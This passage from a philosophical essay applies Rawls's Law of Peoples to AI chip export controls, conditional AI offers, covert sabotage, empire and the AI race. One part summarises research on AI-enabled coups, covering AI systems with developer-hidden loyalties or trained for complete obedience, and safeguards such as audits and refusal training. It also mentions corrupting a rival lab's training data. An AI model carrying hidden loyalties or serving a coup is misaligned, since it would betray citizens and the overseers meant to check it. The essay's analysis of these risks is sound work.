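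Some conditions fall between these two. G42 gave up Chinese equipment and investments under American pressure before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Keeping Chinese hardware away from American chips is a normal security precaution, but demanding that a country's leading technology firm give up its Chinese business altogether comes close to choosing that country's foreign policy, which the Court listed among the matters each state decides freely.

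Officials often have several motives for an export control, so the conditions a buyer must meet to have it lifted are usually better evidence of its purpose than a speech. The UAE gained access through its alliance with the United States and its promises to protect the technology. This suggests that the United States has not used its controls to spread democracy, though they may be objectionable on other grounds.

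Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible" is a third purpose, separate from security against a particular misuse and from political reform. A control with this aim doesn't try to change another people's ways, so it is not intervention in the sense Rawls uses on page 59, but it can still wrong the countries it holds back. On the same page, Rawls says that liberal societies are to cooperate with all peoples in good standing, and that peoples owe one another public reasons for what they do, meaning reasons that other peoples can share. The concern that Malaysian companies may be passing chips to an outlaw state is a reason of this kind, and Malaysia can answer it with evidence. If the only reason given is a wish to stay far ahead of Malaysia, there is no claim for Malaysia to answer.

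By this standard, the tiered rule was hard to defend in Switzerland's case, because Switzerland was no more likely than many first-tier countries to arm an outlaw state. The November rule is easier to defend because it specifies a danger. Its weakest part is the exemption for companies with American headquarters. Washington can punish American firms more easily, which is a fair reason to trust them more, but an honest Malaysian company may lose business in its own country to an American competitor that needs no licence.

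If China's treatment of the Uyghurs makes it an outlaw state, non-intervention is a smaller obstacle to export controls on it. Liberal peoples may then refuse to sell it chips for security, to avoid taking part in abuses, or even to press it to stop them. The United States did something like this in 2019, when it restricted exports to several Chinese AI companies over their part in the surveillance of Xinjiang. But it can't easily describe a sale as a serious danger while taking a quarter of the proceeds. The purpose of the cap on sales to China is also unclear. It could be to limit China's total military potential, which depends on how many chips it has, but because the cap is a fixed ratio to American purchases, it looks more like a way to preserve a lead.

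### When one side controls the supply

Rawls's case for free and competitive trade assumes that the strongest economies do not try to monopolise the market, form a cartel or act together as an oligopoly (p. 43). This assumption is a condition for a free market to be fair, not one of the eight principles. If it fails, the weaker peoples lose the reason he gives them to accept the market's results.

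The assumption is already doubtful for AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes how heavily the Gulf states have bet on Nvidia alone. These companies reached their positions mostly through better engineering, which is not what Rawls had in mind. But governments can turn several such positions into something like a cartel. The Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in restricting exports of chip-making equipment in 2023, and Amodei's coalition would deny chips to every country outside it.

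Export controls against an outlaw state resemble an ordinary arms embargo. A decent people outside the coalition, such as Rawls's Kazanistan, would see them differently, because a group of rich countries would have agreed not to sell it something it needed, although it had threatened none of them.

Segal describes how the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states each hope to gain an advantage in some part of the AI industry, so that they depend less on Washington and Beijing. He doubts they can succeed if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. He adds that AI companies could also cut weaker states off from computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation, without any government telling them to.

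Representatives in the second original position could instead ask for a rule like the one in domestic law that makes a railway or electricity company serve every customer on published terms because customers have nowhere else to go. Countries that control AI chips would have to sell them to every people in good standing on the same conditions, and could refuse only by stating a danger that the buyer could contest. The rule would have to cover companies as well as governments. The leading country would lose some influence but wouldn't have to give anything away, and Rawls already wants peoples to correct the unjustified distributive effects of their shared organisations (p. 43).

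### Paying other countries to become liberal

A leading country could reward countries that agree to reform instead of penalising those that refuse. Amodei proposes using AI's benefits as such a reward. Rawls discusses rewards of this kind in §11.3 (pp. 84–85) and mostly rejects them.

Rawls thinks that an organisation of liberal and decent peoples, such as an ideal United Nations, should not offer its members incentives to become more liberal, because this would set liberal and decent peoples against each other. A decent people may ask for a loan to reform itself, but the lender should treat it like any other loan. A liberal government should not subsidise other peoples' liberalisation as part of its foreign policy either, although private citizens may raise money for the purpose. His main reason is that self-determination is an important good for a people, and that a liberal foreign policy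 should not even appear coercive. He presents all this as "a few orienting suggestions", so it has less authority than the eight principles.

Amodei's offer goes further than the subsidies Rawls had in mind. A country that turns down a subsidy can carry on as before, but making access to chips depend on political support takes away a normal opportunity to trade. Amodei also wants support for a strategy to promote democracy, so if Kazanistan accepted, it would have to help spread the view that its own form of government should disappear.

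Rawls does allow some political conditions. Well-ordered peoples may require a burdened society to respect women's human rights as a condition of assistance, because these rights are common to liberal and decent societies (pp. 110–111). By the same reasoning, a seller could insist that nobody use its chips to track down dissidents or persecute a minority. In his later proposal, Amodei asks members of his coalition to reject AI-powered repression, which is easier to justify than his earlier condition.

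American policy towards the UAE has the opposite fault, because it asks for less than Rawls would have allowed. The United States follows §11.3 in not paying the Emirates to become a democracy, but its official reasons for giving them better access don't mention human rights.

The European Union provides the best argument against §11.3. It has required democracy of its applicants since 1993, and countries from Estonia to Bulgaria reformed their institutions to join, generally with their voters' approval. It would be strange to call that an attack on their self-determination. But EU members make laws for one another, so each has a stake in how the others choose their representatives. A country that sells chips has no such stake in its customers' politics, because they don't make its laws. Countries can also decline to join the EU without ruining themselves, since Norway and Switzerland have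 stayed out and remained rich.

The permission for private funds looks less safe when applied to AI companies than it did for charities in 1999. A foundation that pays for a law school in Kazanistan has little power over the country's government. An AI company might run half the country's hospitals, and if it offered lower prices in return for elections, the government would have little reason to care that the offer came from a company and not a state.

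### Offers that a country cannot refuse

Advocates can reply that a voluntary offer coerces no one. If Kazanistan prefers its assemblies to American AI, it can decline and be no worse off than before. This is a good defence while there are other suppliers. Chinese models are close enough to American ones that a country can often buy elsewhere if it dislikes American conditions.

How much a seller can demand depends on the buyer's next best option. Suppose Kazanistan values access to the leader's AI at 100 and access to a rival's at 90. It will then reject any political condition that it counts as a loss of more than 10. If its only alternative is worth 20, the leader can demand changes that Kazanistan counts as a loss of nearly 80, though the offer may be worded the same way in both cases.

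Oil once gave its sellers this kind of power. In October 1973 Arab producers began to cut output and stopped shipments to countries that supported Israel. In November Japan, which imported almost all its oil, called for Israel to withdraw from the territories it had occupied in 1967, and the producers soon reclassified Japan as a friendly country. It is hard to describe Japan's change of policy as free, even though the producers were only declining to sell something they owned. The World Court's lenient view of economic pressure is more convincing for sugar, which Nicaragua could try to sell to someone else, than for a good that a country can't do without.

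In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher who defended very strong property rights, argued that someone who owns the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes for the water, even if all the other water holes dried up through no fault of his. But he thought a researcher who invents a new medicine may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because other people are no worse off than if he had never invented it, and they can still look for it themselves.

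Defenders of conditional offers will say that AI is like the medicine, because the leader made it and Kazanistan had no claim to it beforehand. This reply is strong as long as others remain free to develop their own AI. It fails if the leader also withholds the equipment they need, as Amodei's coalition would do to its adversaries and might do to others who stayed outside. Nozick's researcher would have a much weaker case if he had bought up the ingredients. Followers could also end up worse off than if nobody had invented AI, for example if their firms could no longer compete or they could not defend their computers against AI-assisted attacks.

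The offer can also become a threat to withdraw benefits after a country has accepted them. A government that adopts the leader's AI will retrain its staff, close older systems and build its hospitals and tax offices around the new one. Ten years later, leaving may be far more expensive than staying out would have been. Long contracts and a right to move data and software to another supplier would reduce this danger, but both help much less when no other supplier exists.

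Rawls's advice not to appear coercive is more important when the supplier has no competitors. A country with decisive AI superiority could still sell AI, give it away or attach conditions about safety and human rights. If it asked for political support in return, neither side could know whether Kazanistan had agreed because it was persuaded or because it had no workable alternative.

### Secret interference

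A leading country might also slow Kazanistan's AI industry in secret. It could corrupt the data on which a laboratory trains its models, or damage a data centre's cooling system. Around 2010 the Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, secretly sabotaged Iranian centrifuges by making them spin at damaging speeds while their operators' screens showed normal readings. Self-defence might excuse sabotage against an outlaw state, but Kazanistan has done nothing to lose its protection against intervention.

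The World Court's test is hard to apply to secret sabotage because the saboteur makes no demands. Kazanistan may blame its own engineers and never learn that anyone interfered. If coercion requires a threat, the sabotage is not coercive. But a country that wants to develop AI, and can't because someone keeps breaking its machines, has lost the decision just as surely as one that gives in to a threat. The British government took a similar view in 2022, when its attorney general described coercive intervention as depriving a state of its freedom of control over matters that are its own to decide. Rawls's principles rule out the sabotage more directly, since they prohibit forceful intervention against any society that honours human rights, even if nobody notices it.

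Spying is a harder case, since it need not damage anything. Rawls does not discuss it there, and many governments spy even on their allies. Representatives in the second original position might accept some spying to check that a laboratory isn't helping make biological weapons, particularly if inspections weren't possible. They would have much less reason to accept the theft of the laboratory's research to benefit the leading state's companies, which would help keep Kazanistan behind.

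Rawls lists democracies that the United States covertly overturned and adds that some people would include Sandinista Nicaragua (p. 53). He thinks it was implausible to call such weak countries a danger. The charge would be more plausible with AI, because a small laboratory might produce something dangerous, and that would make the charge easier to abuse.

Secrecy also removes checks that Rawls relies on. He expects officials to explain their foreign policy to other peoples (p. 56), and citizens to reject officials who violate the standards that peoples share (p. 57). Officials can't explain an operation while keeping it secret, and citizens can't reject them for an operation they don't know about. If a laboratory in Kazanistan really were about to release a model that could help terrorists make a virus, the leading country could publish its evidence, ask for an inspection and stop selling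 the laboratory chips in the meantime. Kazanistan might object to all of this, but it would know the accusation and could try to disprove it.

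## When superiority becomes empire

A liberal country that pressures a decent people breaks Rawls's rules but does not necessarily become an outlaw. Rawls judges the pursuit of empire more severely. He writes that a liberal society cannot justly require its citizens to fight for wealth or natural resources, "much less to win power and empire", and that a society pursuing these interests "becomes an outlaw state" (§13.2, p. 91). He adds in a footnote that so-called liberal societies sometimes do this, which only shows that they may act wrongly.

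### Supremacy without war

Rawls's remark about pursuing these interests seems to concern only war, though the words alone could also cover peaceful means. If they did, a society would become an outlaw by seeking wealth through trade, and so would the country in Rawls's own example that industrialises and ends up twice as rich as its neighbour. The remark comes in a section on the right to war, one page after his main definition of outlaw states, which is also about war. His historical examples fit this reading. Spain, France, the Hapsburgs and later Germany all tried to subject much of Europe to their will (pp. 105–106). The Hapsburgs gained Spain and Hungary largely by marriage, but when Rawls defends calling these states outlaws, he points to their wars (p. 105, n. 32).

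A country could therefore gain decisive AI superiority without becoming an outlaw state, provided it would not go to war to gain or keep it. This condition is demanding because the definition on page 90 concerns what a regime counts as a sufficient reason for war, whether or not it has fought one. If the leading country resolved to bomb any data centre that would allow Kazanistan to catch up, Kazanistan might be too frightened to build one, and there might never be a war. The leader would still be an outlaw state, because it would be prepared to attack a peaceful people merely to stay supreme. A government that wants permanent supremacy probably needs a similar resolve, because it can't be sure of staying ahead if it responds to others' progress only by working harder.

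AI also weakens one of Rawls's objections to wars for empire. He says that a liberal state may conscript its citizens only for the sake of liberty (p. 91), but a state with an army of robots would not need to conscript anyone. Voters who pay for a war only through their taxes may be more willing to support it. The fifth principle would still forbid a war for empire, because it protects the people under attack as well as the people sent to fight.

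### Empire and hegemony

Rawls does not define empire, but Michael Doyle does in *Empires* (1986). In a passage that Postcolonial Brittany quotes, he describes an empire as a system in which one society controls both the internal and external policy of another. A hegemon controls only its allies' external policy. It decides whom they may fight or join, but leaves them to govern themselves.

World History Encyclopedia uses ancient Greece to illustrate the difference between hegemony and empire. Sparta was a hegemon because it led a league of states but took little interest in their domestic politics. Athens forced a supervised version of its own democracy on its allies, which made it an imperial power even when it replaced tyrants. This contrast understates Sparta's interference. Thucydides writes that the Spartans made sure friendly oligarchies governed their allies. Sparta interfered more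 in other cities once it had no equal, and after defeating Athens in 404 BC it put thirty oligarchs in charge there.

Proposals for using an AI lead fall on the same scale. Selling AI services, or setting technical standards that others find convenient, is neither hegemony nor empire. Telling customers which other countries they may buy from is a step towards hegemony. Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to China is hegemonic in intention, since China would accept limits on dangerous AI but keep its political system. However, while a country can give up a missile without changing how it runs its hospitals, whoever decided which AI models China could train would also influence its hospitals, factories and police. The United States would therefore find it hard to keep its promise not to interfere.

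Amodei's original plan is closer to the Athenian model, because it ties AI's benefits to support for spreading democracy. His later proposal, which leaves coalition members full authority over their own affairs, is more like a Spartan league. But Athens' empire also began as a voluntary alliance against Persia. Rawls quotes the Athenians' explanation that they accepted an empire when others offered it and then kept it for "security, honor and self-interest" (p. 28, n. 27).

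A state can have an empire without appointing governors to run it. According to Wikisum's *Doyle*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, Doyle allows for informal empires and for control through economic or cultural dependence. The notes associate informal empire with dominant states that draw their legitimacy from popular participation, with merchants and settlers more than soldiers and officials, and with a world of one or two great powers. A democracy with large AI companies and a decisive lead would fit this description closely. If a company's models drafted a foreign government's budgets and advised its judges, the company's home government could influence those budgets and rulings by having the company change the models.

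This possibility weakens the defence of American power in the Washington Examiner's *Hegemony, Not Empire*. The article argues that the United States is not an empire because it sends no governors, imposes no laws and levies no taxes abroad, but these are only the signs of formal empire. It also says America does not permanently garrison its forces abroad, though American troops have been in Germany and Japan since 1945. But a foreign garrison does not prove foreign control. Germany opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003 while hosting tens of thousands of American troops.

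On Doyle's account, as Wikisum summarises it, dependence becomes empire only if the stronger side can successfully use force against resistance. Its control also has to last, usually for ten or twenty years, which is the difference "between a stickup and slavery". A country with decisive AI superiority has the necessary force by definition. If its lead lasted only a few months, it could take what it wanted from other countries, but its control would be too brief to count as empire unless it used those months to stop anyone else from catching up.

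Nexon and Wright (2007), in *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate*, suggest another way to recognise an empire. Empires rule through local intermediaries and have different contracts with the different societies they control, and divide and rule replaces the balance of power. So one warning sign would be countries competing for the leader's favour instead of combining against it. The American chip deals with individual Gulf states resemble this a little. But the Gulf states still govern themselves and can buy AI from China, so the deals do not amount to an empire.

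### Peace by power and peace by satisfaction

Rawls distinguishes three kinds of peace, following the French sociologist Raymond Aron (p. 47). The distinction answers anyone who accepts that a decisive lead could become an empire but replies that empires have often kept the peace. Under *peace by power*, the distribution of strength keeps states from fighting, because their forces balance, one state dominates the others, or one has absorbed them. Under *peace by impotence*, states do not fight because each could destroy the other, as the nuclear powers can. Under *peace by satisfaction*, no state wants anything it would have to take from another.

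Aron holds that peace by satisfaction requires states not to seek more territory or rule over other populations. They also must not try to expand in order to gain material or human resources, spread their institutions, or enjoy the pride of ruling. Rawls agrees that a lasting peace requires all this, and he thinks liberal democracies would comply.

A peace that depends on one democracy's AI is a peace by power. A coalition that seeks military superiority partly to promote democracy also breaks the condition about spreading institutions. That condition seems to bar a country from extending its own power to promote reform abroad. It cannot bar all support for reform, because Rawls also says that promoting human rights should be a fixed concern of every just and decent regime's foreign policy. On this reading, a government may host lectures on free elections at its embassy, but it may not seek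 command over its neighbours to make them hold such elections.

Aron also thought peace by satisfaction lasts only if it includes every society. One strong state "embarked on expansion and glory" is enough to restart the cycle of war and preparation for war (p. 48). Advocates of an AI race can use this point, since they fear China will be that state. Rawls takes the danger seriously, but his remedy is for the Society of Peoples to develop new institutions and practices to constrain outlaw states, and he does not suggest that one people should become supreme. Aron's warning applies to the leading democracy too, because if its voters ever chose an expansionist government, nobody could constrain it.

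### Stability for the right reasons

Rawls describes two ways a peace can be stable (pp. 44–45). In a balance of forces, states keep the peace because breaking it would do them more harm than good, so it may end when their relative strength changes. A peace is *stable for the right reasons* if it rests partly on the parties' allegiance to its rules. Rawls thinks peoples acquire this allegiance through what he calls moral learning. As they obey the Law of Peoples over time, with an evident intention to comply, they begin to trust one another and gradually accept the law as an ideal of conduct as well as an advantage.

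A permanent democratic lead, the "eternal 1991" that Amodei hopes for, would interrupt this process. Weaker countries could still learn whether the leader was trustworthy, because it could break the rules whenever it liked, but the leader could not learn whether they were, because they would have to comply whatever they thought of the rules. It would never have good evidence that giving up its lead was safe, so a government that had meant its supremacy to be temporary might keep it indefinitely.

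Advocates can reply that people sometimes come to believe in an arrangement they first accepted out of necessity. Rawls says that religious toleration began as a truce between hostile faiths and only later became a moral principle (p. 113). But the faiths agreed to that truce largely because neither could defeat the other. If one side had won the Thirty Years' War outright, it would have had much less reason to learn toleration.

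West Germany and Japan are more encouraging cases. The Allies imposed new institutions on both after 1945, and both became liberal democracies that willingly support the international order. But the occupation of Japan ended in 1952 and West Germany's in 1955, partly because the United States wanted allies against the Soviet Union. A country with decisive AI superiority would not need allies in the same way. If it wanted to follow the example of these occupations, it would have to decide in advance when and how it would hand power back.

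### A world state without citizens

The hope for a permanent lead also conflicts with Rawls's rejection of world government, by which he means a unified regime with the legal powers that central governments normally have (p. 36). A supreme country would not be a world government in this sense, since it would have no legal authority to tax foreigners or put them on trial. But to keep its lead forever, it would have to stop everyone else from building comparable AI, which would require monitoring data centres and laboratories all over the world and punishing governments that disobeyed.

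Rawls argues that a world government would either turn despotic or break up. He quotes Kant, who thought that laws lose vigour as a government's territory grows, so that a "soulless despotism" eventually falls into anarchy (p. 36, n. 40). Kant was writing when orders travelled by horse and ship, whereas a government with advanced AI could watch every province at once and replace disloyal officials with machines. Such a government might be less likely to break up, but its subjects would have less chance of escaping it if it became despotic.

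In one respect, rule by a supreme democracy would be worse than a world state, which could give everyone a vote. Rawls refuses to count ancient Athens as a liberal democracy, because it had slaves and the 30,000 or so people who could attend its assembly were "autocrats ruling over a population of 300,000" (p. 52, n. 66). Those people were about one in ten of the population, while Americans are about one in twenty-five of the world's. The comparison would be unfair to a leader that prohibited a few dangerous uses of AI and otherwise left other countries alone, but it becomes fairer the more the leader decides for them.

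### The case for a restrained leader

Defenders of an American lead can point out that a state does not have to use its power. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to conquer the Soviet Union. In 1946 it even proposed international control of atomic energy. This is evidence that a democracy can restrain itself, but it is limited because the United States had few bombs at first and the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe. War would have brought heavy losses, which a country with decisive AI superiority would not face.

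A dominant country can also provide order that others fail to provide. In the nineteenth century the Royal Navy freed about 150,000 people from slave ships. But Britain used the slave trade as a reason to bombard Lagos in 1851, and it annexed the city ten years later. A leading country that policed dangerous AI would have similar opportunities to extend its control, and its officials might sincerely believe that the world benefited. Rawls cites Churchill's remark that the British Empire's fortunes were "inseparably interwoven with the fortunes of the world" as an example of wishful thinking by powerful politicians (p. 6, n. 8).

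Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* disputes that the United States is restrained at all. It argues that autocracy is an internal characteristic, and that what matters to other countries is whether a government is aggressive. It finds the United States far more dangerous than China by this test. Its evidence includes the invasion of Vietnam, the wars after 2001, the seizure of Venezuela's president and the threat to take Greenland by force.

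The article judges China too generously because it never mentions Taiwan. But it is right that we should apply the same test to China and the United States. If China's threat to invade Taiwan counts against China, then an American threat to take territory from Denmark, a liberal people and an ally, counts against the United States.

On Rawls's view, the article is wrong to treat a country's internal character as irrelevant to its conduct abroad. Wenar and Milanovic explain in *Are Liberal Peoples Peaceful?* that Rawls thinks liberal societies are peaceful because of their internal political structures. He does not think their citizens are unusually just or good (p. 8). If he is right, we can trust a leading liberal state only while it keeps those structures. This matters because Doyle, whose work supports the idea of democratic peace, finds contradictions as well as achievements in liberal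 states' foreign policy, according to Columbia Law School (2025).

### Whether the leader would remain a liberal people

Rawls lists five things that a constitutional democracy needs, besides formal liberties, to prevent excessive inequality and remain stable for the right reasons (p. 50):

- fair equality of opportunity, especially in education
- a decent distribution of income and wealth
- government as employer of last resort, or other policies that provide long-term security and meaningful work
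- basic health care for all citizens
- public financing of elections, and public information about policy

Rawls hypothesizes that the more fully democracies meet these conditions, the less likely they are to fight without a good reason (p. 49). He does not say how far a country can fall short before its conduct suffers.

The United States already falls well short of Rawls's standards. It does not guarantee health care or work to all its citizens, and candidates for national office depend mostly on private money. Rawls writes that when rich companies pay for campaigns, lobbyists in effect write the laws and Congress becomes a place where laws "are bought and sold" (p. 24, n. 19). Given such failings, he is not surprised that democracies intervene in weaker countries or even fight expansionist wars (p. 53).

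AI could make several of these conditions harder to meet. Amodei expects it to eliminate many jobs and concentrate wealth. Current Affairs criticises him for relying partly on the rich to give money away out of obligation to society. Donations might relieve some hardship, but they would not satisfy Rawls, who wants society to assure all citizens of the means to use their freedoms. People who depend on a few donors are also poorly placed to vote against those donors' interests.

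The last condition, public information, conflicts with the way companies may develop the most powerful AI. In Gultasli's interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought gives perhaps even odds that AI will begin to improve itself very rapidly within five years. People can see a new data centre but not a company improving its algorithms on computers it already has. The company might also withhold its best systems, either to use them for its own research or because they would be dangerous in public hands. Either way, Davidson says, a few hundred or a few thousand people could control an enormously powerful technology while everyone else knew little about it.

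This comes close to the hidden, unaccountable corporate power that Rawls does not want directing a liberal people's government (p. 24). A company would violate this condition if officials depended on it so heavily for advice, intelligence and weapons that they could no longer refuse its demands. Merely having secrets does not violate it.

The government could take control of the companies instead, but that creates another danger. Amodei and Aschenbrenner fear that AI would free dictators from relying on people who can refuse orders. In the Gultasli interview, Davidson expresses the same fear about elected leaders whose AI systems are trained for "complete obedience". Rawls says that a liberal people's government must not be an "autonomous agency pursuing its own bureaucratic ambitions" (p. 24) and that nobody may use an army against its own people (p. 26). A president with an obedient AI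 workforce could violate both rules with very few accomplices.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with loyalties that their developers have hidden, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. Their remedies include training AI to refuse to help with a coup, letting outsiders audit it for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the same capabilities. These measures would help a country meet Rawls's conditions, but they are easier to adopt before anyone has a decisive advantage.

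An international race makes such safeguards harder to defend. Davidson thinks that rapid crises could tempt democracies to give one trusted leader more power, which he considers extremely dangerous. He also says that companies and governments frequently invoke China to justify speed. Rawls warned of this "handy appeal to national security" when he discussed American coups abroad during the Cold War (p. 53). AI companies would gain from military contracts and laxer regulation, so they have a reason to exaggerate the threat, and legislators need evidence from people who would not profit from the race. The threat may still be real, and Davidson himself thinks it very important for democracies to develop advanced AI before authoritarian states do.

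Rawls also suggests that a full explanation of European empires would have to examine the chartered companies that held monopolies from the Crown (p. 54). By 1765 the East India Company, a private business, was collecting taxes in Bengal. Some of its officials came home rich enough to buy seats in Parliament. An AI company that ran another country's public services could likewise gain power there before voters in its home country had agreed to it, then use the profits to influence their elections.

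If a democracy won the race and later became a dictatorship, the rest of the world would face the danger that the race was supposed to prevent. The country's own citizens would have lost their best hope of outside help. Foreign armies ended Germany's dictatorship twelve years after its democracy collapsed in 1933, but no foreign army could overthrow a dictatorship with decisive AI superiority.

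## How much superiority self-defence allows

The main reason people give for racing to build superior AI is the fear of a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. They think a democracy needs superior AI to protect itself, and Rawls's fifth principle does give peoples a right to fight in self-defence. It is harder to say how much power that right lets a country build in peacetime, because Rawls wrote more about when to fight than about how heavily to arm.

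### When a people may fight and when it may arm

Rawls writes that well-ordered peoples go to war only when they "sincerely and reasonably believe" that an outlaw state's expansionist policies seriously endanger their safety and security (pp. 90–91). The belief must be well founded as well as honest. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and many Americans sincerely believed in it. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, far fewer than the United States. The danger must also come from the other state's aims, not only from its capabilities. France could destroy American cities with its nuclear weapons, but this gives the United States no reason to attack France.

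This test would be too strict for arming, because a country that built no defences until it was in serious danger would usually be too late. But Rawls does not think every government is automatically entitled to armed forces. He says the question of a right to prepare militarily does not arise for a society considered without neighbours, and that he would deny the right if it did (p. 26). Armies are for defence against outlaw states, so how heavily a people may arm depends on how dangerous those states are. Its government needs evidence of that danger, though the evidence can be weaker than a war would require.

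Roberts, in *War and Peace in The Law of Peoples*, contrasts this view with that of the American philosopher Michael Walzer. Rawls says he follows Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) on the conduct of war, but Walzer thinks a political community may defend itself simply because it exists. For Rawls, the right comes from the Law of Peoples, so governments have only the war powers that a reasonable version of that law allows. A right based on mere existence might let a country claim whatever amount of power made it safest, whereas Rawls's view limits it to an amount that other peoples could reasonably accept.

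### What Rawls's nuclear exception covers

The book comes closest to a rule about peacetime arming when Rawls says that well-ordered peoples need "some nuclear weapons" to keep outlaw states at bay (p. 9). He adds that they must make sure those states do not obtain such weapons, and leaves it to experts to work out how.

Self-defence clearly supports deterrence, the ability to make an attack do the attacker more harm than good. Deterrence does not require equal forces. For decades China had at most a few hundred nuclear warheads and the United States had many thousands, but the United States still had good reason not to attack. Similarly, a country with somewhat weaker AI could deter a stronger rival if its missile submarines stayed hidden and its power grid could survive cyberattacks.

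Parity is easy to justify when weaker AI would leave a country defenceless. A country needs a model about as good as the attacker's if no weaker model can find and repair the flaws in the country's software in time.

Self-defence may also justify a modest lead, because governments cannot measure one another's progress exactly. Suppose American intelligence can judge China's progress to within six months. If the two countries look level, the United States may be six months behind, so it has to look six months ahead to be sure of parity. The two-year lead that Aschenbrenner recommends would then be a real lead of at least 18 months, which is far more than the uncertainty requires.

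Some kinds of superiority are mainly defensive. From 1889 Britain aimed to keep a navy at least as strong as the next two largest combined. The fleet could protect the food imports Britain depended on and prevent an invasion, but Britain's army was too small to conquer Germany. A lead in AI is less reassuring, because the same models could improve a country's armies, cyberattacks, spying and weapons research at once.

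The nuclear exception gives the least support to overwhelming superiority. Rawls allows for keeping "some" nuclear weapons, which would be an odd way to describe an arsenal big enough to overpower everyone. Advocates of such superiority could point out that he also wants to keep outlaw states from obtaining nuclear weapons at all, which seems to call for more than deterrence. But that comparison better fits narrower denials, such as withholding a model that could help design a virus, because most AI models with military value also have civilian uses, unlike nuclear warheads.

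AI has one moral advantage over nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence usually threatens to kill huge numbers of civilians, and Rawls calls it a great moral question whether anyone may ever use such weapons. AI that shot down missiles, or disabled them before launch, would protect a country without that threat. Ronald Reagan argued for missile defence in 1983 on the ground that it is better to save lives than to avenge them. But a country that can stop every missile can attack others without fear of retaliation, which is partly why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

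### The case for racing in self-defence

A defender of racing could still argue that deterrence, parity and a modest lead will all fail. China threatens to take Taiwan by force and is probably an outlaw because of its treatment of the Uyghurs. With decisive AI superiority, its government could conquer Taiwan and then dictate terms to everyone else. We usually want governments to wait for clear evidence of aggression, but here the evidence would arrive too late for anyone to resist. A treaty would offer little protection if a few months of cheating were enough to win. The right of self-defence normally includes helping one's allies (p. 91, n. 2), and most of them cannot build the best AI themselves. On this argument, the United States has to reach decisive superiority first, to protect them as well as itself.

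The weakest step in this argument is the last one. Self-defence requires that China be unable to overpower others, not that the United States be able to. The two are equivalent only if someone is bound to gain decisive superiority. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report reasons to doubt this. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and other analysts think spies would soon steal any breakthrough. Neither point is certain. But a government can make it less likely that anyone gains decisive superiority by paying for quieter submarines, more secure networks and manual controls for its power stations. Those defences threaten no one, so it should try them before it tries to overpower the world.

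The argument also assumes that China is racing for decisive superiority, which Rendall and colleagues think is far from clear. They do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they trace much of the talk of a race to American technology companies, which gain from it. On the other side, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has pointed out that the head of China's Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. But this is a company's plan, not the government's, and American companies have similar ones. China's threat to Taiwan is still the best evidence of expansionist policies, and it is a more direct justification for helping Taiwan defend itself than for racing to superintelligence.

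Racing would bring its own serious risks. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) put the chance that a race ends in catastrophe at 15 percent, an informed guess based on surveys of AI researchers. Advocates of racing weigh such risks against the chance of permanent tyranny. Rawls distrusts such calculations in wartime, because reasoning only about means and ends "justifies too much, too quickly" (p. 102). He was writing about the bombing of cities, and a government has to weigh costs when it sets a military budget. But his warning is more relevant when the same calculation would excuse putting peaceful countries at one government's mercy.

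### A duty to offer negotiations

Rawls holds that the United States owed the Japanese people an offer of negotiations in 1945 before it took drastic steps such as fire-bombing their cities and attacking Hiroshima and Nagasaki (p. 101). He thinks an offer could have worked, because the emperor had told his government in June to look for a way to end the war. He also thinks the war was effectively over by August, but he says that whether or not it was, a liberal democratic people owes its enemy such an offer because of the kind of people it is.

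Unlike wartime Japan, China is neither defeated nor at war with the United States. Still, if a liberal people owes an offer to a country that attacked it, it is hard to see why it would owe less to a rival that has not. Rawls holds that a just war aims at a lasting peace, especially with the present enemy (p. 94). A government that hopes for such a peace with China has even more reason to seek terms before a conflict begins.

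An offer of negotiations has to come while the other side can still say no. In July 1945 the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, which set out terms for Japan's surrender and stated that there were no alternatives. Rawls does not mention it, but he would presumably call it an ultimatum. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China is closer to Potsdam than to what Rawls had in mind, because Washington would present its terms once China knew it could not win. The two governments' existing dialogue on AI could become an offer made in time, but only if they can discuss American restraint.

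Advocates of decisive superiority will worry that China would use the talks to catch up. That is a reason to keep strong defences during negotiations, as the United States did throughout its arms talks with the Soviet Union, but not to delay negotiating until China is helpless.

### The security dilemma

Even a purely defensive buildup can start an arms race. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of this problem, the security dilemma, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Many steps a country takes to make itself safer make other countries less safe. Those countries arm in response, and everyone may end up in more danger, although nobody wanted to attack anyone.

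Even the modest lead that seemed reasonable becomes a problem when both states seek it. If the United States needs an estimated lead of six months in AI to be sure that it is not behind, so does China. They cannot both be six months ahead of each other, and each is likely to take the other's attempt as a sign of hostility.

Jervis thought the danger depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether countries can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. A fortress does not threaten neighbours, because it cannot be used to invade them. The worst case is a weapon that favours the attacker and looks the same whatever its owner intends. AI may be close to that case. A model that finds flaws in software can help to repair or exploit them, and a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show which use is intended. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count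 than planes or missiles. Two governments could therefore disagree about which is stronger and go to war, each expecting to win.

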